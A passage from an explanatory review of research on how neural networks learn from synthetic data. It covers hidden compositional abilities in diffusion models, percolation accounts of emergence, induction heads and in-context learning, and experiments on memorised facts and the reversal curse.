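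They suspected that the network could already combine size and colour at the turn, even though its pictures were still wrong. To check, they loaded checkpoints from five training runs and requested the small blue circle in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt. In the second, an internal intervention, they strengthened the part of the network's representation of the prompt that stands for a concept such as blue. In the third, overprompting, they made the colour in the prompt more extreme than usual, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

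With ordinary prompts, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Neither method worked much earlier, which suggests that the methods drew on an ability the network had already learned rather than supplying it.

Another test helps explain the delay. Park and colleagues replaced the module that converts the prompt into internal activity in earlier checkpoints with the version from the end of training. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, this made them work from roughly the same point in training as the interventions did. The rest of the network was therefore ready by then, and the remaining training mainly taught the network to process the prompt correctly.

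Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, in which Nanda and colleagues found that a circuit formed gradually before accuracy jumped. In Park and colleagues' experiments, even the hidden ability seemed to appear suddenly. However, they judged that ability by the finished images, so a slower change inside the network could have come first.

Incomplete descriptions widened the gap between ability and performance. The researchers trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and removed the word "red" from some of the descriptions of triangles. As they removed it from more descriptions, the networks drew purple triangles, and eventually red ones, when asked for a blue triangle. With half of the labels missing, three of five runs still failed on ordinary prompts after 2,000 steps, while overprompting worked in all five after about 1,000. The researchers compare this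 to an image generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one, probably because few captions mention that a strawberry is red.

### Results with photographs

Both groups of experiments included a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "with hat". Okawa and colleagues used gender, smiling and hair colour as the three concepts. The network again tended to learn combinations later the further they were from the training data, but it learned one withheld combination before some of those it had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of women in the photographs.

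Park and colleagues used two concepts at a time. With gender and smiling, the path again turned from concept memorisation towards the withheld combination. With gender and hats, the network had still not learned to draw women in hats from ordinary prompts after 2 million steps, and mostly drew women without hats. Internal interventions did produce women in hats, and their accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps.

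This is the best evidence in the paper that hidden abilities aren't confined to coloured circles. The test is limited, though, because the researchers chose two labelled concepts, knew which combination was missing, and trained the network themselves. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover concepts that depend on one another or describe relations between objects, as many real concepts do.

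### A theory of the order of learning

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) replaced the images with points in space to make the problem solvable. Each concept is an axis with a cluster of training points on it, and the network only has to output the point it receives. The test point combines the centres of all the clusters, just as a small blue circle combines two changes that the training images show one at a time. The distance μ from the origin to a cluster represents concept signal, and the spread σ of the points along the axis represents the diversity of the examples.

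For a one-layer linear network with tiny starting weights, the share of a concept that the network has learned at time *t* is

1 − e^(−at), where a = σ² + μ²/s

and *s* is the number of concepts. Take two concepts with signals of 1 and 2, both with a spread of 0.05. Their values of *a* are about 0.5 and 2, so at *t* = 1 the network has learned 39% of the weaker concept and 86% of the stronger. More diverse examples can make up for a weak signal. If the spread along the weaker concept's axis were greater than about 1.2, the network would learn that concept first.

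This formula gives the order of learning and explains why progress slows towards the end, but it can't produce a path that bends. Yang and colleagues needed two layers to produce a bend. They dropped Saxe and colleagues' assumption that the weights start lined up with the patterns in the data, and found that the concepts then interfere with one another.

The two layers together act as a single matrix, with one entry for each pair of axes. In a fully trained network, the entries that connect a concept to itself are 1 and the cross-connections are 0. But early in training, all the entries grow. Suppose size has the stronger signal and the connection from size to colour happens to start positive. A large value for size then also raises the output for colour. This accidentally reduces the error at the test point, where both values should be high. As the network learns size properly, the cross-connection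 shrinks, the colour output falls back and the error rises. Then colour's own connection grows, and the error falls again and stays low.

The researchers call this detour swing-by dynamics. They looked for it in a diffusion model trained on red and blue circles of two sizes, with small blue circles left out of the training data. The model's error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again. The theory had predicted the temporary rise, so the result is stronger evidence for it than a curve fitted afterwards would be. Because the error can rise again, early improvement on unseen combinations can be a false sign of generalisation.

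The theory doesn't explain Park and colleagues' main finding. Its inputs are the concept values themselves, rather than prompts that the network could map to the wrong values, so it doesn't distinguish between having an ability and being able to use it.

### An invented language

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies combinations of words instead of images. Its invented language has a grammar, which fixes the order of the parts of speech, and type constraints, which determine which words can go together. In English, for example, such constraints would let "walks" follow "man" but not "telephone".

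The language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among ten classes. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in that class. The training sentences link each entity to only 270 of the 1,800 properties in its class (15%), so the researchers could test the network on valid pairs that were not in the training data.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on new sentences at every step. In 80% of the examples, it wrote sentences freely. In the rest, it either unscrambled sentences or wrote sentences containing given words.

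The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects and objects go with which verbs jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect, and soon afterwards it improved at the other two tasks. Descriptive properties, such as "tall", took longer. Accuracy on these stayed slightly above 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, for thousands of steps and then climbed to 30–35%.

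Lubana and colleagues use this pattern to propose a stricter definition of emergence. Several tasks, not just one, must suddenly improve together, at the same time as the network learns a structure in the data that those tasks depend on, such as the grammar. Physicists call a quantity that tracks the formation of such a structure an order parameter. The researchers use two, the share of sentences that are grammatical and the share that obey the type constraints.

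They calculate that a network relying on memorised pairs would reach only 15–20% on descriptive properties when the final climb began. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears, because a network that writes freely can produce mostly memorised pairs. The probabilities it assigned to ready-made sentences are better evidence. Valid sentences with unseen pairs were almost as probable as those with familiar pairs, while sentences that broke the type constraints became much less probable.

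### Percolation on a graph of entities and properties

Lubana and colleagues use percolation theory, which studies how scattered links join into a connected whole, to explain the late climb. They draw a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, and link an entity to a property if the two appear together in the training data.

Suppose the network has seen that a man walks, a man is stoic, a lawyer walks and a telephone rings. A path leads from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", so the network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic, but no path leads from "lawyer" to "rings".

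When there are few links, the graph consists of many small clusters, and the network can infer little. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and *p* the share of all possible pairs that have appeared. Each entity has links to about *p*K properties, and each property has links to about *p*E entities. Going from an entity to its properties and on to their other entities therefore multiplies the number of entities within reach by about *p*²EK. If this number is below 1, the chain dies out. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing until it takes in a large part of the graph. The threshold is where it equals 1:

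p = 1/√(EK)

At that point, √(EK) pairs have appeared. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,025 of the 16.2 million conceivable pairs. Dividing the words into ten equal classes doesn't change the total number of pairs that have appeared by then.

New pairs appear at a steady rate early in training, so the number of steps to the threshold should grow with the square root of the number of properties, K. Lubana and colleagues varied K from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the climb by a factor of about 1.6. When they divided the number of steps by √K, the start of the climb in free writing lined up across the languages. The timing of grammar and verbs hardly changed, as expected, because they had added only descriptive properties.

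The fit supports the theory, but not very strongly. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, which is a narrow range for measuring an exponent. For one of the measures, one way of aligning the curves was consistent with any exponent from 0.5 to 1, although a second way favoured 0.5.

The theory also gives only the proportion by which the climb shifts as the number of properties changes, not when it begins. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive and each step uses 128 sentences, so 4,025 pairs would have appeared within about 130 steps, but the climb began thousands of steps later. The network may have to see each pair several times before the link counts, and Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times when they estimate what memorisation can achieve. But the exponent relating the threshold to the number of properties should then be between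 0.8 and 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences doesn't fit. The number of steps before it appeared grew in proportion to K^1.5, or by a factor of about 4.2 over the same range. With 1,800 entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation, but suspect that the network also needs time to learn the unscrambling procedure.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes percolation as a data-centric account of emergence. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the delay to learning which tokens to attend to. The two accounts are compatible, since a network may need both enough links and the right attention pattern.

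### Newer tests and deployed models

In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, four of the eight combinations were enough for the network to learn the rest. The task is harder when concepts have more values. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on up to 8 shapes and 16 colours, always with about 15,000 images. When each shape appeared in only two colours on average, the networks got about 40% of the withheld combinations right. With four colours per shape, they got between 59% and 100% right, and with six or more, they got 100% right.

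More images of the same combinations did not consistently help. This agrees with the percolation picture, in which repeating a pair adds no new link, although Sethi and colleagues did not look for a threshold. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that recognise images. Even with four times as much training data, their accuracy was 60–80% lower on unseen combinations. A greater variety of concepts and combinations did help. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), diffusion models also failed more often as the researchers withheld more combinations.

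Sethi and colleagues also found that skills are not always independent, although the multiplicative formula assumes they are. One network learned size, position, shape and colour together and drew every withheld combination correctly within the range of its training data. When they asked for positions outside that range, the network placed no object correctly, and its accuracy on shape fell from 100% to 32%, even though the shapes were familiar. Its accuracy on colour was unaffected.

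It is much harder to draw conclusions about deployed image generators. Outsiders usually can't tell which combinations were in the training data, so an unusual picture may be a new combination or a variation on something the model has seen. Sethi and colleagues prompted eight pretrained text-to-image models. None followed instructions about size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. These failures are also ambiguous, because the models may lack the abilities or the prompts may have failed to bring them out.

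Park and colleagues' experiments show that the second case is possible, but not how common it is in large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites their work as evidence from synthetic data that new abilities coincide with abrupt changes in training. The paper leaves open how to predict when abilities will appear in real models, and which hidden abilities could be brought out by better prompts or fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues suggest using the Pythia checkpoints to look for a shared structure that forms just before several abilities improve.

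## Experiments on learning from examples in the prompt

The networks in the concept experiments could use only what they had stored in their weights. Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. When a model is trained on natural text, it is hard to tell whether it has learned the task from the examples or recognised one from its training data. In a controlled environment, researchers decide how many tasks the training data contain, how often each recurs and how examples cluster, so they can test the network on tasks that the data did not include.

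### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the copying done by induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which an induction head favours "sat". This takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head passes information from each token to the next, so the vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
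2. In the later layer, the second "cat" looks for tokens that have "cat" recorded as their predecessor, and finds "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

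The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference increased abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the network design so that the heads formed at a different time, the increase shifted with them.

Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads do most in-context learning, partly through a looser version that matches similar tokens instead of identical ones. Removing heads gave them strong causal evidence in small networks made only of attention layers, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) has since reported that removing induction heads sharply reduced accuracy on artificial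 sequences of repeating patterns in every language model tested. Induction heads should be good at such patterns, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

### Bursty and skewed training data

Nobody designed language models to learn from examples in the prompt. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. Words in natural text are bursty, meaning that a rare name may be absent from most documents but appear ten times in one. Some words are also much more common than others.

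The researchers used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A 12-layer transformer was given eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and had to label a ninth. In bursty sequences, the character in the ninth drawing appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the researchers picked characters at random.

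Each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore solve a bursty sequence either by copying the label from the context or by using a label stored in its weights from earlier sequences, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. To separate the two strategies, they tested the network on unfamiliar characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could get only from the context, and on familiar characters that didn't appear in the context, which required in-weights learning.

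As the number of bursty sequences in the training data increased, the network got better at learning in context and worse at remembering labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The researchers then rotated and flipped the drawings to make 12,800 classes, which strengthened in-context learning further. Some of that gain may have come from symmetrical characters, which look the same after flipping and so ended up with several labels. In a separate experiment, giving characters several labels encouraged in-context learning.

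No network in these experiments was good at both strategies until the researchers made some characters much more common than others, with the *k*th most common appearing in proportion to 1/*k*^α. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the network remembered the ten most common characters and learned unfamiliar ones from context, but it never memorised the rare characters. With 12,800 classes, the ten most common would make up about 29% of the drawings, compared with less than 0.1% if all classes were equally common. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value of α may depend on the training setup.

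Learning in context also depended on the network's design. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and have no attention, never learned in context on the same data, even when they matched the transformers in size and depth.

### What happens before the jump

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced these effects in a much simpler setup. Random vectors replaced the drawings, and the network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. There were 32 possible labels, and each prompt contained eight labelled items.

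To study the jump, Reddy included many sequences with new items. Accuracy on these rose slowly at first, then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick a label from the prompt at random, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, the two halves of an induction head formed, with each label attending to the item before it and the item to be labeled attending to the correct label.

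The network was already learning to attend to labels during the slow phase, so Reddy tested whether the jump depended on this step. Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that had only three adjustable numbers, one for each kind of attention. The jump still occurred when Reddy fixed the number for attending to labels in general at zero. This two-number model also reproduced the effects of burstiness, the number of classes and unequal frequencies.

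Reddy attributes the suddenness to the chain of operations in an induction head. The second layer can't match items until the first has marked each label with its item, but those marks are of little use until the second layer can match against them. Deep linear networks have a similar difficulty, since progress in one layer depends on the other. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that these heads form later when contexts are longer, which is consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that longer inputs prolong the plateau.

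The effect of unequal frequencies also makes sense if the two strategies develop independently at different speeds. The network quickly memorises common items, while the many rare ones keep the loss high enough to push the network towards in-context learning. Once it can learn in context, the loss is close to zero and memorisation stops.

### How many tasks a network needs

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, each new task was only a new pairing of drawings and labels. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem with an exact best answer. Each prompt contains up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and its output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The network has to predict the output for each new input. A "task" is one set of eight weights,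 and the training data contains a fixed number of tasks, M.

Two strategies are possible. A memorising network works out which of its M training tasks best fits the examples and uses the weights it remembers. A generalising network calculates the weights from the examples, using a method called ridge regression. With a single weight, noise of variance 0.25 and weights drawn from a standard bell curve, the estimate is

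weight = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + 0.25)

where *x* is the input and *y* the output. Suppose the only training tasks were *y* = *x* and *y* = −*x*, and the prompt gives four examples with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. The memorising strategy settles on a weight of 1, the nearest it knows, and more examples won't change that. Ridge regression gives 8/4.25, or about 1.88, and gets closer to 2 with more examples.

With fewer than about 16,000 training tasks, more training examples per task moved the network away from ridge regression and towards memorising the training tasks. With more than about 33,000 tasks (2^15), additional examples moved it towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given the lowest possible training loss. Raventós and colleagues call the point between these numbers the task-diversity threshold.

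The threshold depended on the network and the task. A smaller network's threshold was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights in each task doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which is exponential.

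These networks solved tasks they had never seen, but all the new tasks were weighted sums from the same distribution as the training tasks. It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to a language model, because nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning doesn't always last. Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their networks first relied on the context and later switched to remembered labels. Aaditya Singh and others studied this in a 2023 paper, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Raventós and colleagues saw something similar below their threshold, where networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

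In 2024 Core Francisco Park and others used mixtures of Markov chains to study how such strategies replace one another. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, according to a table of probabilities. The training data come from a fixed number K of these tables. Suppose the prompt is

A B A B A C A B A

A network that only counts states would predict A, which makes up five of the nine states. One that counts pairs would give B a probability of about 75%, because B followed A three times out of four. Both strategies work for any chain. A memorising network instead uses the counts of states or pairs to identify which of the K tables produced the sequence, then looks up the answer in that table.

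Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced these four strategies in a two-layer transformer with ten states. The network always began by counting states. With few chains, it then moved to memorising, and with many, it jumped to counting pairs. With an intermediate number, it learned to count pairs and later switched to memorising.

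Researchers traced the parts of the network that carry out each strategy by cutting one connection at a time. Counting pairs uses an induction head, which relies on the first layer attending to the previous state. The more accurate form of memorising also needs this step, but its second layer spreads attention over the whole prompt to build a summary of the chain. The two strategies therefore share their first step but compete to make the prediction.

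Gibson and colleagues find two thresholds with different causes. The first depends on whether the network learns to count pairs before it memorises the chains. The time it needs to learn to count pairs does not depend on K, so counting comes first only if there are enough chains to slow down memorising. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) had also attributed the switch to learning speed. The second threshold is set by the network's capacity. Above it, the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains, so it should never go back to memorising.

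The researchers inferred the second threshold, K₂, from how long generalisation lasted. This duration grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ made generalisation last about four times as long. The formula implies an infinite duration at K₂, but no finite experiment can confirm that generalisation never fades rather than fading extremely slowly.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

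*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) asks why a network would learn a generalising strategy if memorising fits the training data better. Its answer is that generalising is simpler, because the network needs only a single procedure instead of having to store every task.

They treat training as a process of weighing evidence for the two strategies. After N training steps, the balance between them is

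η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex that strategy is. The network's prediction should be a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising. This weight is 5% at η = −3, 50% at η = 0, and 95% at η = 3.

Early in training, N is small and complexity dominates, so the network generalises. As evidence builds up, the better fit of memorising outweighs its complexity. The two are equal when

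N = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would make generalisation last four times as long, and so would halving the difference in loss. Adding tasks increases the difference in complexity and reduces the difference in loss, because there is more to store and less to gain from storing it. With enough tasks, the switch may come too late to be observed, which would look like a task-diversity threshold.

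The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary file-compression programs. They fitted only three numbers, α, γ and β, where β controls how strongly complexity counts. They tested the formula on regression, a classification task like Reddy's, and a task in which the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn based on earlier draws. Across 72 sets of conditions, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions for regression. Average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urn task.

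This is impressive for a formula that uses no information about the weights, but some of the success comes from the choice of strategies. In most conditions the networks closely followed one of the two strategies, so the formula mainly had to predict where the switch would occur. It was less accurate for the longest-lasting cases of generalisation, where the last two switches did not happen at the predicted times. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and that file compression is a crude measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

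The account conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' finding that networks trained on a very large number of tasks, above the threshold, only moved closer to the generalising strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues saw even these networks drift slowly towards memorising, at least with the urns. If they are right, the threshold reflects how long the researchers trained the networks, rather than a permanent change in what the networks learn. Gibson and colleagues' second threshold suggests that limited capacity can make generalisation permanent, but they studied a different task.

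Larger networks may be more prone to memorising. As Wurgaft and colleagues widened the layers after attention, the fitted penalty on complexity fell and the networks switched more readily to memorising. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging their small network raised the threshold, although enlarging their main network did not change it.

### Copying and composing in language models

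In the experiments so far, researchers chose all the training data. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a controlled task to test language models trained on natural text. The prompt defines made-up word endings. In one example, -il means "small", -or means "big", -um means "one" and -nak means "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations, such as *zud-or-um* for one big zud, and the model has to produce the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

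Of 17 models, six gave clearly more probability to the copied answer, eight gave clearly more to the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference. The copied answer got 80% of the two answers' combined probability in Pythia-12B and 9% in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Yang and colleagues then followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model with many saved checkpoints, through its pretraining. At each checkpoint they prevented the model from attending to one part of the prompt and measured how its preference changed. Early on, the ending in the closest example had the most influence. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word that specifies the missing ending ("many" in the example) became the most influential. Yet the model did no better than guessing among the four possible forms until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it didn't write the correct form unaided in 15% of cases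 until about 3.6 trillion.

So the model was using the right part of the prompt long before its answers improved, much as Nanda and colleagues' network built its circuit before its accuracy rose. This order isn't universal. Seven of the 17 training runs the researchers followed ended above chance, and three of those seven met all six of their criteria for this pattern. Even in OLMo-2-7B, the two changes came at about the same time when codes replaced the word endings. The influence of the requested word showed no lasting decline in this model, unlike in-context learning in the toy networks that later memorised their tasks.

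The researchers also continued pretraining SmolLM2-1.7B for a billion tokens and replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents that each defined a set of endings and then used them to answer questions. After only 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic, the share of probability on the copied answer had fallen from 82% to almost zero. By the end, the model wrote the correct form 99% of the time, compared with 1% after ordinary training.

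Scores on five other tests of combining instructions changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result alone is weak evidence about transfer, because none of the five tests had met the standard the researchers set in advance for a usable test. Five models with 7 to 8 billion weights provide better evidence, because they could already do some of the outside tasks. Training small add-on sets of weights on the synthetic documents brought these models to between 91% and 100% on the word-ending task, but no model met the researchers' criterion for improvement on the outside tasks. One model gained 0.12 on one outside task but lost 0.07 on another, and OLMo-2-7B lost about 0.2 on a test of turning commands into sequences of actions.

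The researchers used a smaller SmolLM2 model, with 360 million weights, to investigate what the model had learned from the documents. They penalised attention to the misleading ending in the ten heads that favoured copying. This almost eliminated that attention, but the model still never wrote the correct form, so removing a wrong source of information evidently doesn't teach a model how to use the right one. In Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, by contrast, directing attention to the right bits was enough to make learning fast. Documents in which every requested combination had already appeared with another word worked about as well as documents that required new combinations, so the useful practice was apparently in looking up definitions and applying them.

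Training on a different kind of exercise transferred more widely. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises, each containing a definition of a label, term or rule and a question that depended on it. After training on these, SmolLM2-1.7B was 17.6 percentage points more accurate at classifying questions from an unfamiliar dataset when the prompt used made-up names in place of the real category names. However, its preference for copied word endings did not change.

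## Language models trained on invented text

The word-ending experiments mostly used models already trained on huge amounts of natural text. In "Physics of Language Models", Allen-Zhu and several co-authors instead train networks from scratch on text written by a program: strings from invented grammars, biographies of invented people, or school arithmetic problems. The networks are ordinary transformers, mostly GPT-2 with a newer way of representing token positions.

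### Invented grammars

In Part 1 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained networks on strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. A context-free grammar generates each string. It starts from a single symbol and replaces every symbol with two or three others, level by level, until only those digits remain. In one grammar, for example, the symbol 10 can become 8 9 9, the symbol 8 can become 1 2, and the symbol 9 can become 3 3 or 1 1. The symbol 10 can therefore produce

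1 2 3 3 1 1

Working backwards from the digits to the symbols is harder, because 3 3 1 could also come from a single 8. The strings can be up to 729 digits long, and deciding which digits belong together may require information from distant parts of the string.

The researchers varied how ambiguous the grammars were. Even on the hardest grammar, a network the size of GPT-2 Small reached a loss only about 0.0006 per digit above the lowest possible. The network can't have memorised the strings, since this grammar probably allows more than 10^80 of them.

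The textbook method for this problem, dynamic programming, works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch of the string, stores the answers, and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. To find out whether the network did something similar, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to recover the symbols above each digit. These symbols had never appeared in the network's training data. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right 93–100% of the time, depending on the level, compared with 45–71% for an untrained network. The information about a stretch was around its last digit, the first point at which a network reading from left to right has seen the whole stretch. Some attention also went from the end of one stretch to the ends of its neighbours, where a dynamic programming method would look up the answers it needs to combine.

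The attention patterns are weaker evidence than the probes. In one variant of the network, attention depended only on the distance between tokens, so it couldn't single out the ends of stretches. Probes recovered the symbols from this network just as accurately, and its loss was only 0.0009 above the minimum. Attention to the ends of stretches may help, but a network evidently doesn't need it to represent the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that the method is similar to dynamic programming, because the algorithm can be implemented in too many ways for them to identify one. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) follows how a computation of this kind emerges in stages.

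### Facts that a network memorises but can't use

Part 3.1 (2023) is about facts, which are arbitrary and have to be memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and randomly gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer's headquarters determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. A program then wrote one sentence about each fact, choosing from about 50 templates. Slightly reworded, one biography reads:

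Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She grew up in Princeton, NJ. She attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She studied Communications. She worked for Meta Platforms. Her job was in Menlo Park, CA.

One of the six questions about her is "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and the answer is Princeton, NJ.

The researchers pretrained a network on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The network had therefore read the facts it needed and practised the type of question, but had seen no questions about the people in the test. The researchers varied how many versions of each biography the training data contained.

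| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The network in the first row had memorised its biographies. Given the text up to a fact, it predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. Even its 9.7% score on the questions overstates its ability to answer them. It got a third of the birth dates right, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name, and always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the work cities right. A network with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better on the questions.

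To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped each biography just before a fact and trained probes to predict the facts still to come. In the network trained on one version of each biography, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token immediately before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The network had linked the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date and the university, instead of to the name. A question supplies only the name, so the network can't recall the employer. In the network trained on five shuffled wordings, the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them. Shuffling sometimes puts the sentence about the employer first, so the network has to learn to predict the employer from the name alone.

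Two other changes to the data helped. Adding the questions about half of the people to pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one version of each biography. The researchers also added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original people then rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies hadn't changed. The network had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names in general. Ordinary text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect, so the varied examples have to resemble the facts in question.

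Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning is often too late to make a memorised fact usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in eight pretrained models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They taught the models invented facts in a single fixed form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was a meaningless token standing for "mother". They then briefly fine-tuned each model on ordinary questions about some of the facts. With 50 facts and one wording of the question, a 1.5-billion-weight model's average accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. For facts about who wrote which book, fine-tuning on a single fact was enough to reach about 76%. Memorising for longer also helped. When the model was fine-tuned on 50 of these facts, it reached only 35% after 3 memorisation passes but 98% after 20.

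The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in at least two ways. Wu and colleagues' models had already been trained on a lot of varied text, which may have had the same effect as the celebrities. Their facts also contained only a name, a token and an answer, so the answer could not become attached to a birth date or university. Part 3.1 therefore shows that memorised facts can be unusable, but not that this is common in models trained on the web.

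### Comparing and reversing stored facts

A network that can state a fact may still fail to reason with it. In Part 3.2 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took a network that could give almost everyone's birth date and major, and fine-tuned it on questions such as whether a person was born in an even month. After training on questions about 10,000 people, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote down the month before answering, its accuracy was 94%.

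Comparisons were harder. The researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary rank and asked the network which of two people had the higher-ranked major. With 50,000 people in the training set, the network scored 54% when it answered directly and nearly 100% when it first wrote down both majors. Practice at writing down the majors didn't improve its direct answers.

Reverse lookup failed almost completely. The network couldn't give even a person's first name when the question listed all six facts. Varying the wording and shuffling the sentences made no difference, because the name still came first in every biography. Accuracy improved only when the researchers put some of the facts before the name. The original biographies train a network only to predict facts from names.

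Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure at about the same time and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned existing language models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the prompt gave the description instead of the name, the correct name was no more likely than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

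Allen-Zhu and Li saw similar weaknesses in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave the correct birth dates for the people in one test 99% of the time, but when it had to say directly which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52% of the time. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 66% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had trained on, so these tests illustrate the results from invented text but can't confirm their cause.

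Allen-Zhu and Li called reverse lookup a fundamental limitation of generative language models. Later work suggests it comes from the training method. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same computing power.

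### Two bits per weight

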